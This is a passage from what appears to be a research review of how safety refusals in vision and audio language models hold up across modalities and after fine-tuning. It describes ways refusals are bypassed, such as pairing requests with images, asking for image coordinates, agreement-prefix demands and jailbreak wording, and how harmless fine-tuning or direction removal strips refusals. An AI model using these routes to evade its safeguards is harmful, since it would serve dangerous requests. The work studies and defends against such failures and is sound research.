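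Zhang, Feng and colleagues, who found that adding a blank canvas made some models more cautious, also tested whether the longer input was responsible. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of harmless but risky-sounding prompts without an image and 73% to 86% with blank canvases of increasing size. When they instead padded the text with neutral filler to match the number of image tokens, it refused 47% to 54%. The effect therefore depended on the presence of an image rather than the length of the input.

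A model's refusal can still depend on whether an image is present, but adding an image no longer always weakens safety. This fits the view that models learn refusals for particular kinds of input, since later developers probably taught their models how to respond when an image is attached. It conflicts with a version of that view in which images always bypass refusals.

### Requests to locate things in an image

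Newer models can also answer with the coordinates of a point or a box in an image, which researchers call visual grounding. A robot or another program may act on those coordinates without anyone reading a reply. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (October 2026) built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair used the same image and question, but one asked for an answer in words and the other for a location. In one pair, the question was where in a room someone could inject drugs without staff noticing. The model declined to answer in words but drew a box around the spot when asked for a location.

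| Average refusal rate, five models | Answer in words | Location in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| Social bias | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Physical danger around robots | 43.8% | 12.7% |

The two versions differ in the form of the answer, not in the input modality, since both include an image. The comparison extends the view from the modality of the question to the modality of the reply. Models learned to refuse when replying in words, and they refuse much less when replying with coordinates.

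Shayegani and colleagues also placed the requests on an axis computed from text alone, where 0 is the average activation for harmless prompts and 1 the average for harmful ones. Harmful requests for a location averaged 0.08 in VisionReasoner-7B and 0.23 in Qwen3-VL-8B, close to the harmless end. They then fine-tuned the language backbone on a mixture that included refusals of such requests, keeping the encoder and projector frozen. After this, the averages for harmful requests rose to 0.49 and 0.56, while those for harmless requests for a location moved much less, to 0.11 and 0.25.

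As the view predicts, the models treated harmful location requests differently from harmful text before this training. But when the same images came with a request for words, the requests lay further towards the harmful end of the text-based axis, so the presence of an image doesn't by itself determine where a request falls. The training that produced the new refusals also moved requests along this existing axis, which suggests that it connected them to a mechanism the backbone already had.

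To see whether refusals carry over between the two forms, Shayegani and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on each kind of safety data separately.

| Refusal rate for direct harm, Qwen3-VL-8B | Answer in words | Location in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.0% | 9.7% |
| Safety data with answers in words only | 86.5% | 1.8% |
| Safety data with locations only | 95.6% | 94.2% |

Refusals taught in words did not carry over to locations, but refusals taught with locations did carry over to words. The failure to carry over to locations may partly come from the rest of the training data, which included 1,548 ordinary location requests that the model always had to answer. That run also had only 20 refusals, compared with 100 in the other. Training on location refusals also raised refusals of harmless requests on a separate benchmark from 15.3% to 55.0%, so some of the apparent transfer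 to words may be general caution. Even so, the last row is not what we would expect if refusals always stayed in the form in which a model learned them.

### Could it be one mechanism that images rarely trigger?

However, a model could have a single refusal mechanism that is hard to trigger from images. The steering experiments with text-derived refusal directions suggest this, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue it in detail in *MMAligner*. They tested 972 requests both as text alone and as text combined with an image. The combined form lowered refusals by an average of 31.6 points in four open models, 26.0 points in GPT-5.4-mini and 22.1 points in Gemini 3 Flash. Two judge models found that at least 97% of the harmful pairs kept the same intent, and most of the unsafe replies engaged with that intent, so the models had generally understood what the user wanted.

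Zhang, Li and colleagues then used text requests to find a boundary in the activations beyond which a model refuses. Most harmful requests with images did not cross it. When the researchers moved the activations for image requests across the boundary, the models refused the requests, including harmless ones. Training four models to place harmful image requests beyond the boundary raised the average refusal rate to 99% and reduced performance on ordinary tasks by less than 2%. In their view, the models could still refuse, but the image requests were not triggering that ability.

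Wei and colleagues agree that models recognise the harm but describe the failure differently. They used questions whose text was openly harmful and found that those a model answered formed a separate cluster from both harmless and refused requests. Many of the harmful answers contained safety warnings. When refused requests were pushed towards that cluster, models gave harmful answers to 68% to 80% of them. If images made harmful requests look harmless, the answered ones should have landed among the harmless requests.

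Someone who thinks safety stays with its modality can accept most of this, because text and images could reach a shared final stage by different routes. The route from images might hardly exist in some models. The neuron experiments are compatible with a separate route for images, since many refusals of harmful pictures remained without the text neurons.

Li and colleagues' evidence that image safety is spread over at least 50 directions would also fit this view, but their control with random directions weakens that evidence. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing 50 image-derived directions lowered refusals of harmful pictures by 53 points, but removing 50 random ones lowered them by 25. Removing one image-derived direction lowered refusals by 30 points, compared with 5 for a random one. After subtracting the random results, the drop is 28 points for 50 directions and 25 for one, so a single direction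 accounts for nearly all of the effect.

The view has the most trouble explaining why several recent models refuse harmful words printed in an image almost as often as typed ones. In *Text2VLM*, Downer, Craven and colleagues (2025) moved the harmful words of text requests into an image and found that two older models, LLaVA-1.6 and VILA-1.5, refused less often, though these models often failed to understand the task. If a model can read the words and then refuses, its text safety has carried over to words in images. The view would then apply only to harmful content that is pictured rather than written.

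### Consequences for each kind of fine-tuning

If refusals stay with the modality in which a model learned them, harmful fine-tuning should weaken them mostly in the modality of its training data.

| | Test on text-only requests | Test on requests with image-grounded harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Training on harmful text** | Refusals fall | Refusals change little |
| **Training on harmful images, backbone trainable** | Refusals change little | Refusals fall, if the model had any |

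The right-hand column has to use harmful content that is in the image, because training on harmful text could make a model less likely to refuse harmful typed questions without changing how it responds to pictures. On this view, benign fine-tuning should follow the same pattern with smaller changes, and safety training in text should not protect against harmful pictures.

The training objective also gives a reason to expect text refusals to survive fine-tuning on harmful image data. The loss is large only where the model gives the target answer a low probability. If the model already answers harmful image prompts, training on them has little refusal to overcome, and the updates can change the style and content of the answers instead. Training on harmful text, by contrast, has to overcome refusals from the first example.

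That argument equally supports a single mechanism that pictures rarely trigger. Under either view, a model like LLaVA-1.6, which responded safely to under 1% of Xu and colleagues' toxic pictures, could keep its text refusals after training on harmful images. A model that already refuses most harmful pictures, such as Qwen3.5-9B, would allow a fairer test, because the training would have to suppress existing refusals.

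## The view that it depends on how the input reaches the language model

On a third view, whether damage to refusals crosses between text and images varies from model to model, depending on how the encoder and projector present an image or a sound to the language backbone. The other two views each give one answer for all multimodal models, either that the damage crosses or that it mostly stays in the modality of the training data. On the third view, training in one modality should change refusals in the other if the backbone receives vectors that it handles much like text, but the modalities should be more isolated from each other if those vectors lie far from text.

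The main evidence comes from models that take speech. They have the same basic design as LLaVA, with an audio encoder in place of the image encoder. Some refuse nearly all harmful spoken requests before any fine-tuning, so a drop in refusals is easier to detect in them than in LLaVA-1.6, which refused almost no harmful image requests to begin with. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni on harmless spoken questions. In most conditions, the models then answered a larger share of harmful requests.

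### What a frozen encoder rules out

Roh and colleagues froze the audio encoder and trained only LoRA matrices in the backbone. A recording of a harmful request therefore reaches the backbone as the same vectors before and after fine-tuning. If the model refused the request before fine-tuning and answers it afterward, the change must be in the backbone.

If the encoder were trainable, the result would have a second possible explanation, because training on speech might have changed the representation of the harmful recording that the backbone receives. Freezing the encoder also makes training on speech comparable with training on text, because both runs then update the same matrices and the only planned difference is whether the questions are spoken or written.

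Roh and colleagues describe this as a control that text and vision models don't provide. But developers of vision-language models often freeze the image encoder too, as Liu and colleagues did for LLaVA, so researchers could run the same experiment with images.

### The same questions as speech and as transcripts

The training questions came from SD-QA, a set of 6,083 factual questions recorded by native speakers from 11 English accent regions. A typical one asks when the polio vaccine was developed, and the answer to imitate is "1955". Roh and colleagues suspected that harmless questions do more damage the more they resemble harmful requests. For this comparison, they transcribed the questions and used a sentence-embedding model to turn each transcript into a vector e of length one. They did the same with the harmful prompts and computed each question's distance from the nearest one:

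d(i) = min over j of (1 − eᵢ · eⱼ)

Here i is a harmless question and j runs over the harmful prompts. Even the questions closest to the harmful prompts are innocent. One of them is which organisation the 9/11 attackers belonged to, and its nearest harmful prompt is about terrorists infiltrating a government agency.

The researchers then trained Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on the closest quarter of the questions, once as recordings and once as transcripts, for the same number of steps. They left out Kimi-Audio because its public training code requires audio. To test the trained models, they played them the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, read out by a speech synthesiser, and used a classifier to judge whether each reply was harmful.

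| Harmful answers to 520 spoken requests | Before fine-tuning | After training on transcripts | After training on speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% (40) | 2.12% (11) | 20.19% (105) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% (1) | 16.35% (85) | 9.42% (49) |

Neither of the first two views predicts both rows. The Qwen2.5-Omni result fits a shared mechanism, since training on text alone removed refusals of spoken requests. Audio Flamingo 3 looks more like a model with separate safety behavior for each modality, because only speech training weakened its spoken refusals. Even so, its modalities were not fully isolated, since text training cut the harmful answers to spoken requests from 40 to 11.

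All the harmful test requests were spoken, so the runs with fine-tuning on transcripts measure transfer from text to speech, while those with fine-tuning on speech measure damage within one modality. Roh and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning on speech weakens refusal of written requests, which would be the speech equivalent of testing whether fine-tuning on images weakens refusal of text requests.

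The contrast in Audio Flamingo 3 held with more of the data. Speech training led to harmful answers 14.23% of the time with the closest half of the data and 32.12% with the closest three-quarters, while text training kept the rate below its starting value throughout. The results for Qwen2.5-Omni are less regular. Text training did more damage than speech training in most conditions but not all, and the rate after speech training was 12.50% with half the data and 2.69% with three-quarters.

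Repeating these runs also might not give similar numbers. When Roh and colleagues trained Audio Flamingo 3 on recordings of the three-quarters of questions farthest from the harmful prompts, it gave harmful answers to 2.31% of requests, compared with 32.12% for the closest three-quarters. Those two training sets share two-thirds of their questions. Either the remaining third has a very large effect or results vary greatly between runs, and the published results don't include a measure of that variation. The seven-point gap between text and speech training in Qwen2.5-Omni is much smaller than this difference of about 30 points.

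If the difference between the two sets is real, it is a problem for any account based on the route alone, because all of these recordings reached the backbone through the same encoder and projector, yet some made the model less safe and others made it safer. The content of the examples evidently matters too. Training on spoken data with step-by-step reasoning, for example, left Audio Flamingo 3 within 0.6 points of its starting rate.

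How the recordings sound may matter as well. Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers to 87.12% of the requests after training on the closest quarter of the recordings. When the researchers added café noise to the same recordings, leaving the words unchanged, the rate after training was 0.96%, and with traffic noise it was 18.46%. The researchers also selected training questions by the sound of the recording, using a network that is sensitive to voice and recording conditions. Training on the quarter that sounded most like the harmful requests raised Qwen2.5-Omni's rate to 23.46% and lowered Audio Flamingo 3's to 2.88%.

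Roh and colleagues conclude that acoustic detail is preserved on the way into Qwen2.5-Omni but lost on the way into Audio Flamingo 3. However, a single synthetic voice read all the harmful requests, so recordings that "sound close to harmful speech" may only sound close to that voice. The tests also don't show how the fine-tuned models would respond to a person making the same requests.

### Is the projector responsible?

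Both backbones started as Qwen2.5-7B, a text model, so Roh and colleagues look for the cause in the components that process speech before it reaches the backbone. In their account, Audio Flamingo 3's two-layer projector compresses speech into a narrow region far from the one where the backbone learned to refuse text. Refusals in the speech region are inherited and weak. Training on speech changes the backbone's behaviour in that region and erodes these refusals, while training on text changes its behaviour elsewhere and doesn't affect them. They say Qwen2.5-Omni passes the encoder's output to the backbone unmodified, so speech and text occupy overlapping regions and training on either weakens the same refusals.

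Roh and colleagues explain two opposite results with the same claim, that text enters the backbone where the backbone originally learned to refuse. They say this is why text training does not weaken Audio Flamingo 3's refusals, and also why it does the most damage in Qwen2.5-Omni. The two explanations are compatible if text training did weaken Audio Flamingo 3's refusals of written requests, but they did not measure this.

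The two routes look more alike in the developers' own descriptions. According to Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the audio encoder started as Whisper-large-v3, a speech recognition network. The developers first trained an adapter between it and the frozen backbone, then the encoder itself, and finally unfroze every parameter. The backbone therefore receives output from a modified version of Whisper. Goel, Ghosh and colleagues also started from Whisper large-v3 in *Audio Flamingo 3* (2025) and trained it further on descriptions of speech, sounds and music.

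Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni also compress audio over time by about the same amount. In Audio Flamingo 3, Goel and colleagues' encoder produces 50 vectors per second, which a pooling step halves to 25. In Qwen2.5-Omni, each vector covers roughly 40 milliseconds, which is also about 25 per second. Audio Flamingo 3's projector may still move speech further from text, but Roh and colleagues infer this from its design and their results.

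The models differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern. The last training stage of Qwen2.5-Omni's text-writing component mixed written, spoken and visual conversations, which may have taught the backbone to treat a spoken request like a written one, whatever the projector does. Goel and colleagues trained Audio Flamingo 3 in five stages, using data that included eight million audio questions, most of them multiple-choice. Roh and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni with five times the learning rate they used for Audio Flamingo 3 (0.0001 against 0.00002) and half the LoRA rank (8 against 16). These settings can't explain why text and speech training differ within one model, but they make the two models harder to compare.

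Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) more directly tested the claim that speech and text overlap at the input of Qwen2.5-Omni. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, they gave the model the same questions in both forms and compared the activations at every pair of layers with centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of vectors are arranged. Speech activations in the early layers did not resemble text activations from any layer. The two became similar in the middle of the backbone. In the last layers, how strongly the model favoured the right answer over the wrong ones again depended on whether the question was spoken or written.

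The model also seems to rely on the difference between speech and text activations at the input layer. When the researchers rescaled the speech activations there to match the mean and spread of text, accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks fell from 62.3% to 46.8%. So the overlap that Roh and colleagues need doesn't exist where they place it, but it may exist a dozen or so layers later.

A later meeting point would be enough for text training to affect speech, and independent evidence suggests that it does in Qwen2.5-Omni. *Omni-R1* (2025) describes training the model by reinforcement learning with written questions only. The model's score on an audio-understanding test rose from 65.9% to 68.2%, close to the 68.6% it reached when trained with audio. Text-only training was also surprisingly effective for an older model, Qwen2-Audio. These results concern skill, not safety, but they make it more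 plausible that damage transfers from text to speech in Qwen2.5-Omni.

How the input reaches the backbone may well matter. The evidence that the projector in particular is responsible is weak, because it comes from two models that differ in much besides their projectors. Hsu and colleagues found similar differences among four speech models and declined to attribute them to architecture alone. They argue that finding the cause would require models trained on matched data.

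### Recognising harm without refusing

Roh and colleagues also claim that the fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests and have only stopped refusing them. They computed a refusal direction for each original model from the spoken requests it had refused and those it had answered, then measured how far the average activation extended along that direction before and after fine-tuning. In both original models, this value rises steeply between layers 20 and 26 of the 28-layer backbone.

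| Approximate value at layer 26 | Original model | After speech training | After text training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 186 | 34 | close to the original |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 310 | 37 | 42 |

The signal matches Audio Flamingo 3's behaviour, since it fell sharply after the training that made the model less safe but not after the other training. It matches Qwen2.5-Omni's behaviour poorly. Text training left slightly more of the signal than speech training did, yet it led to 85 harmful answers, compared with 49 after speech training. Speech training removed nearly nine-tenths of the signal, but more than 90% of the replies were still harmless.

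The direction for Qwen2.5-Omni probably explains some of this. The original model answered only one of the 520 requests, so the calculation subtracts that single request from the average of the other 519. The result includes everything peculiar to that request, such as its topic, length and wording. Averaging over n requests reduces this noise by a factor of about √n, so the Audio Flamingo 3 direction, which uses 40 answered requests, has roughly a sixth as much.

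That direction has its own weakness, because Roh and colleagues counted as refusals all 480 of Audio Flamingo 3's replies that the classifier did not judge harmful, and some of these may have been confused or unhelpful answers. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, also drew most of their prompts from AdvBench and found that the model refused only 68% of harmful requests.

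Foo and Lee's own experiments give more reliable evidence about Qwen2.5-Omni. They computed directions from 588 harmful spoken prompts and 588 harmless ones on the same subjects, and tested them on kinds of harm left out of the calculation. They removed the direction at one place at a time and recorded the refusal margin, which compares the model's scores for openings such as "I'm sorry" with its scores for openings such as "Sure". Removal at layer 16 lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25, while removal at the projector changed it by only 0.013. Removing the direction in the backbone turned 75% of the model's former refusals into harmful answers.

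The large effect at layer 16 may come partly from the wording of the prompts, because the harmless ones followed templates. With naturally worded harmless prompts, the drop shrank to 1.79, still far more than at layer 8. Removing a few directions at the projector doesn't rule out a role for the audio route, since the margin fell by 4.7 when Foo and Lee set the encoder's output to zero. But their results agree with those of Roh and colleagues on the main point, that the refusal of a spoken request depends heavily on the later half of the backbone.

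Foo and Lee also tested whether speech and text share a refusal direction, but only in Qwen2.5-Omni. On spoken requests, removing the direction computed from written prompts had 99% of the effect of removing the one computed from speech. On written requests, removing the speech-derived direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text-derived one. These results strongly support a shared final stage in Qwen2.5-Omni and explain why text training could damage its spoken refusals. If Roh and colleagues are right about Audio Flamingo 3, the same test should show much weaker transfer there.

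None of this shows that the fine-tuned models still recognise harm. Roh and colleagues point out that the encoder's output is unchanged, but the encoder only represents the sound. The model relies on its backbone, which the training altered, to recognise that a request is dangerous. Roh and colleagues also report that scores on reasoning tasks changed little, from 52.5% to 48.5% for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 59.5% to 60.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni. These scores rule out a general collapse but don't measure whether the models recognise harm.

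Roh and colleagues' best evidence comes from a defence they tested. They took the fine-tuned models that had done worst and added a written instruction to refuse illegal, harmful or dangerous requests. Harmful answers fell from 24.42% to zero in Audio Flamingo 3 and from 30.09% to 0.58% in Qwen2.5-Omni. The instruction doesn't identify which requests are harmful, so the models had to recognise them on their own, unless they had started refusing nearly everything. Roh and colleagues did not report how often the models refused harmless requests under this instruction.

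They also believe that this pattern sets speech models apart from text models, where they think fine-tuning overwrites recognition and refusal together. Research on text models contradicts this. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined activations at two points in a written prompt. At the last word of the instruction, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the end of the prompt, after the template tokens, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

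To check that the first grouping reflects a judgement about harm, the researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally did not. Fine-tuning text models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the internal signal of harm. Fine-tuning therefore seems to commonly produce models that recognise harm but don't refuse, with or without an audio encoder. A better test for speech models would measure at a different position. Roh and colleagues measured at the last input position, where Zhao and colleagues would expect to find the decision to refuse rather than the judgement of harm.

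If fine-tuning damages a shared last step before refusal, the damage should cross between modalities, which fits the results for Qwen2.5-Omni. In Audio Flamingo 3, speech and text training changed matrices in the same layers, but only speech training suppressed the late signal for spoken requests. Supporters of the route view could reply that a weight change affects only the activations it acts on, so speech training may have produced changes that speech inputs activate strongly and text inputs barely activate.

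### Predictions for vision models

If this view holds for images, transfer should depend on how close a model's image activations are to its text activations. Roh and colleagues tested only the counterpart of the first row below. The second row extends their reasoning to the direction they did not measure.

| | Images close to text inside the backbone | Images far from text inside the backbone |
|---|---|---|
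| **Training on text, test on image requests** | Refusals fall | Refusals hold |
| **Training on images with a trainable backbone, test on text-only requests** | Refusals fall | Refusals mostly hold |

If this view is right, training on text should also weaken a model's refusals of pictures of harmful words more than the same model's refusals of harmful photographs. A recorded sentence has an exact transcript, and Foo and Lee caution that a speech model may refuse by forming something like that transcript internally. A picture of printed words is the closest visual equivalent of such a recording, so results from speech models may overstate how much text training affects refusals of photographs.

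Damage can also arise in the projector, which carries image input to the language model. *ProjLens* (2026) reports that training the projector alone can make a model misbehave when given certain images. Safety tests that use only text would not detect this.

These predictions are useful only if researchers decide in advance how they will measure closeness. Image and text representations can be far apart in a backbone's early layers and close in its late ones, so someone who chose the layer after seeing the fine-tuning results could make the view fit almost any outcome.

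The limited evidence from vision models is mildly unfavourable to this view. Li and colleagues found far more refusal neurons for text than for images in all ten models they studied, six whose developers had added vision to a finished language model and four released as natively multimodal. They concluded that how developers integrate vision doesn't fully explain the imbalance. But all ten models pass image and text vectors through the same attention layers, so the study doesn't cover designs like Llama 3.2's. They also didn't fine-tune the models, so their results bear on how safety is organised but not on whether damage from fine-tuning spreads between text and images.

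In a fairer test, researchers would connect one image encoder to one backbone through two different projectors and train both versions on the same data. They would then fine-tune each version on identical examples, once as text and once as images, and test it on both text and image requests. If both versions stopped refusing the same requests, the projector could not explain the difference between Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni.

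## Does training on harmless image data break refusals of text-only requests?

Adding vision to a finished chatbot means fine-tuning it on image data, nearly all of it harmless. To test whether this weakens refusals, researchers can give the original chatbot and the finished vision-language model the same harmful text requests. If one refusal mechanism serves every modality, the vision-language model should stop refusing some of them, as models do after ordinary fine-tuning on text, but if refusals are specific to the modality in which they were learned, it should still refuse nearly all of them.

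### Vision-language models compared with their own backbones

Zong and colleagues made this comparison by giving three vision-language models, and the chatbots they were built on, the same text with no image. The models were LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, both built on Vicuna chatbots, and MiniGPT-v2, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues built on Llama-2-7B-Chat and introduced in *MiniGPT-v2* (2023).

The harmful requests came from AdvBench, both in its plain form and with an added demand that the reply begin with a phrase of agreement. The tests also included XSTest, which has 200 unsafe questions and 250 harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to "shoot a photo".

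| Share of text-only requests answered | AdvBench | AdvBench, agreement demanded | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 3.28% | 69.4% | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.45% | 78.3% | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| Vicuna-1.5-13B | 0.38% | 49.8% | 5.5% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.12% | 74.2% | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 68.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.04% | 22.5% | 16.5% | 88.8% |

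All three models answered more harmful requests than their backbones on every test, but the size of the increase varied by test. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered only about 16 more of the 520 plain AdvBench requests than its backbone, Vicuna, did. It answered the unsafe XSTest questions at nearly three times Vicuna's rate.

MiniGPT-v2 lost far more on plain AdvBench, even though Chen and colleagues trained only rank-64 LoRA matrices on two of the weight matrices in each attention layer. Some of the 19% comes from scoring replies by a list of refusal phrases. When Zong and colleagues rescored the replies with the classifier Llama-Guard, the rate was 12.5% for MiniGPT-v2 and 2.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used each model's default system prompt where it had one, so the two models may not have received the same instructions.

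The models also answered harmless questions more often. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the answer rate rose by 17.0 points on the unsafe XSTest questions and 17.2 points on the harmless ones. The training therefore seems to have made the model more likely to answer in general. *DataShield* (2026) gives the same explanation for the damage from harmless fine-tuning on text.

Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, ran a similar comparison and labelled all 1,800 responses by hand. They put 40 harmful questions, with and without jailbreak text, to LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen-VL-Chat, InternLM-XComposer2 and their backbones. All three vision-language models gave harmful responses more often than their backbones. For LLaVA, the gap was 6 points on the plain questions and 27.5 points with the jailbreak text. But the vision-language models received a white image with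 each question instead of text alone, and a white image can weaken refusals in models of this generation without any further training. The figures therefore combine the effect of the training with the effect of attaching an image.

The losses were much smaller in Xu and colleagues' test with toxic captions, where LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL-Chat responded safely only about one point less often than their original backbones. The third model, InstructBLIP, can't count as evidence because its developers trained only the component that connects images to the language model (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*), so its text refusals could not have changed. The other two results go against the trend, possibly because describing a caption is a milder task than explaining how to commit a crime. A model might keep refusing to describe the caption while becoming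 more willing to explain the crime.

### Harmful examples in ordinary training data

Zong and colleagues suspected that the training data contained some harmful examples. They ran Llama-Guard over LLaVA-1.5's training set of about 665,000 examples, and it flagged 247 as unsafe, or roughly one in 2,700. These included explicit sexual material, insults aimed at religions and public figures, references to drug abuse, and jailbreak prompts in several languages. The jailbreak prompts read like logged chatbot conversations, so some of the 247 probably came from the text-only part of the data. Qi and colleagues broke Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals with only ten harmful examples, although they didn't mix in any harmless data.

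Zong and colleagues then removed the flagged examples and trained the models again.

| AdvBench requests answered | Backbone | Original data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, all backbone weights trained | 3.28% | 6.45% | 5.77% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA | 3.28% | 10.62% | 5.96% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, all backbone weights trained | 0.38% | 2.12% | 1.73% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, LoRA | 0.38% | 4.42% | 0.96% |

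Cleaning helped the LoRA versions most. For the 7B model with all backbone weights trained, the improvement was three or four requests, and under Llama-Guard's scoring the rate rose from 6.9% to 9.4% after cleaning. The effect is clearer on XSTest, where that model answered 26.5% of the unsafe questions before cleaning and 22.5% after. Vicuna answered 9.5%, so about three-quarters of the increase over Vicuna remained. Zong and colleagues note that Llama-Guard probably missed some harmful examples, so the remaining increase can't be attributed entirely to harmless data.

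Before the training data was cleaned, LoRA did more damage than training all the backbone's weights. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a few examples and so picked up more from the harmful ones. A higher learning rate may also explain the difference. When Zong and colleagues later fine-tuned the same models for safety, they used a learning rate 20 times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, and Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates generally weaken refusals more. If the original runs differed in the same way, LoRA's larger updates could explain the result equally well.

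### Filtering text and images before training

In their study of vision-language adaptation, Lee and colleagues first removed every training example whose question or answer Llama-Guard-3 classified as unsafe, and every example whose image a separate detector flagged as sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable. They then followed the LLaVA-1.5 recipe with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the backbone. They used two text-only tests, SorryBench and WildJailbreak. SorryBench consists mainly of direct harmful requests, while WildJailbreak contains many requests worded to get around refusals.

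| Harmful responses to text-only requests | SorryBench | WildJailbreak | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6.5% | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| After training on filtered image data | 26.2% | 58.1% | 54.4% |

The rise from 10.4% to 54.4%, the most striking figure in this literature, mostly reflects results on WildJailbreak. The combined rates are so close to the WildJailbreak rates that WildJailbreak must supply nearly nine-tenths of the requests. On SorryBench, the model still responded safely almost three-quarters of the time.

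Differences between the tests also explain why these results look much worse than Zong and colleagues'. The public LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 6.45% of the AdvBench requests but gave harmful responses to 58.7% of the requests here.

The model kept its other abilities when it lost its refusals. Its average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and multilingual skill was 51.4 both before and after the image training. The share of harmless XSTest questions it refused fell from 68.0% to 19.6%. Zong and colleagues saw the same shift towards answering everything.

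Lee and colleagues conclude that the adaptation itself weakens safety even when the data is safe. The size of the rise supports them, because a few examples missed by the filters are unlikely to have caused all of it. But they didn't train the same backbone on the unfiltered data, so their results can't show how much the filtering helped. They also report repeating the experiment with Vicuna, where the rate rose from 11.6% to 58.7%. All four scores they give for that model match those they give for the public LLaVA-1.5-7B, so it may be the released model, whose developers didn't filter the data in this way. The evidence that training on filtered data weakens safety therefore comes mainly from one backbone.

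### Which layers matter

Lee and colleagues compared activations, though they say that the image training altered the weights of certain "safety layers". They gave harmful questions to the original backbone and the adapted one and computed the cosine similarity between the two models' activations at the last position in each layer. The similarity was close to 1 in the early layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had identified as important for refusing malicious requests, and about 0.2 in the deeper layers.

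This pattern doesn't show where the damage is, because every layer works on the output of the layers before it. A change in layer 5 would also lower the similarity in layer 20, even if layer 20's own weights stayed the same. Lee and colleagues got better evidence by repeating the image training with one block of layers frozen.

| Layers kept frozen | Harmful responses, text-only | Harmful responses, with images | Accuracy on ordinary image tasks |
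|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 65.1% |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 65.2% |
| 15 to 31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 48.3% |

Only freezing layers 6 to 14 helped. It prevented about 17 points of a 48-point rise in harmful text responses without reducing accuracy. About two-thirds of the rise still occurred with these layers frozen, so changes elsewhere in the backbone are enough to weaken refusals. Differences of a few points mean little, because the rate in the first row is about four points higher than the rate in the main experiment, which used the same recipe.

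Freezing these layers reduced harmful responses by 17 points on text requests but only 6 points on image requests. This fits the view that safety learned in one modality doesn't carry over to the other, since these layers hold refusals that the model learned from text. It fits equally well with a single refusal mechanism that images rarely trigger, because preserving that mechanism would do little for requests that don't trigger it.

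### Did text-only conversations do the damage?

The training sets in these experiments also included text-only data. LLaVA-1.5's mixture has about 40,000 text-only conversations from ShareGPT, where people shared their chats with ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues put only one modality in each batch, so about one update in 17 trained the backbone on text alone.

Fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken text refusals even if the data contains no images. Harmless text had this effect on the models that Qi and colleagues tested in 2023, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports it for newer ones. After one pass of training on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, harmfulness scores on a scale from 0 to 1 rose substantially, to 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B and about 0.2 for two larger Qwen2.5 models.

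| Training run | Backbone | Examples without an image |
|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna-1.5 | About 40,000 ShareGPT conversations, 6% of the total |
| Zong and colleagues, MiniGPT-v2 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Unnatural Instructions, in the last of three stages |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Probably the ShareGPT conversations |
| Qi and colleagues, LLaVA-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-Chat | None |

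Chen and colleagues added Unnatural Instructions to MiniGPT-v2's training because extensive training on images can reduce a model's ability to hold a conversation. *MM1* (2024) describes mixing in a small amount of text for a similar reason, so the problem extends beyond LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2. Lee and colleagues call their data LLaVA-Instruct, a name first used for a dataset in which every example had an image. But their data probably included text-only examples too, because they followed the LLaVA-1.5 recipe and grouped examples by modality within each batch, which would be pointless if all the examples had images.

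Qi and colleagues come closest to separating the two causes. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on each of three harmless datasets, with the same learning rate and batch size, and gave the model the same system prompt before and after each run. The share of harmful instructions whose responses received the worst grade rose from 0% to 18.8% after training on LLaVA-Instruct's image conversations, compared with 16.1% after Alpaca and 12.1% after Dolly, which are both text. Image conversations alone weakened refusals about as much as ordinary text did. But LLaVA-Instruct has 158,000 examples and Alpaca about 52,000, so the image run involved roughly three times as many updates as the Alpaca run.

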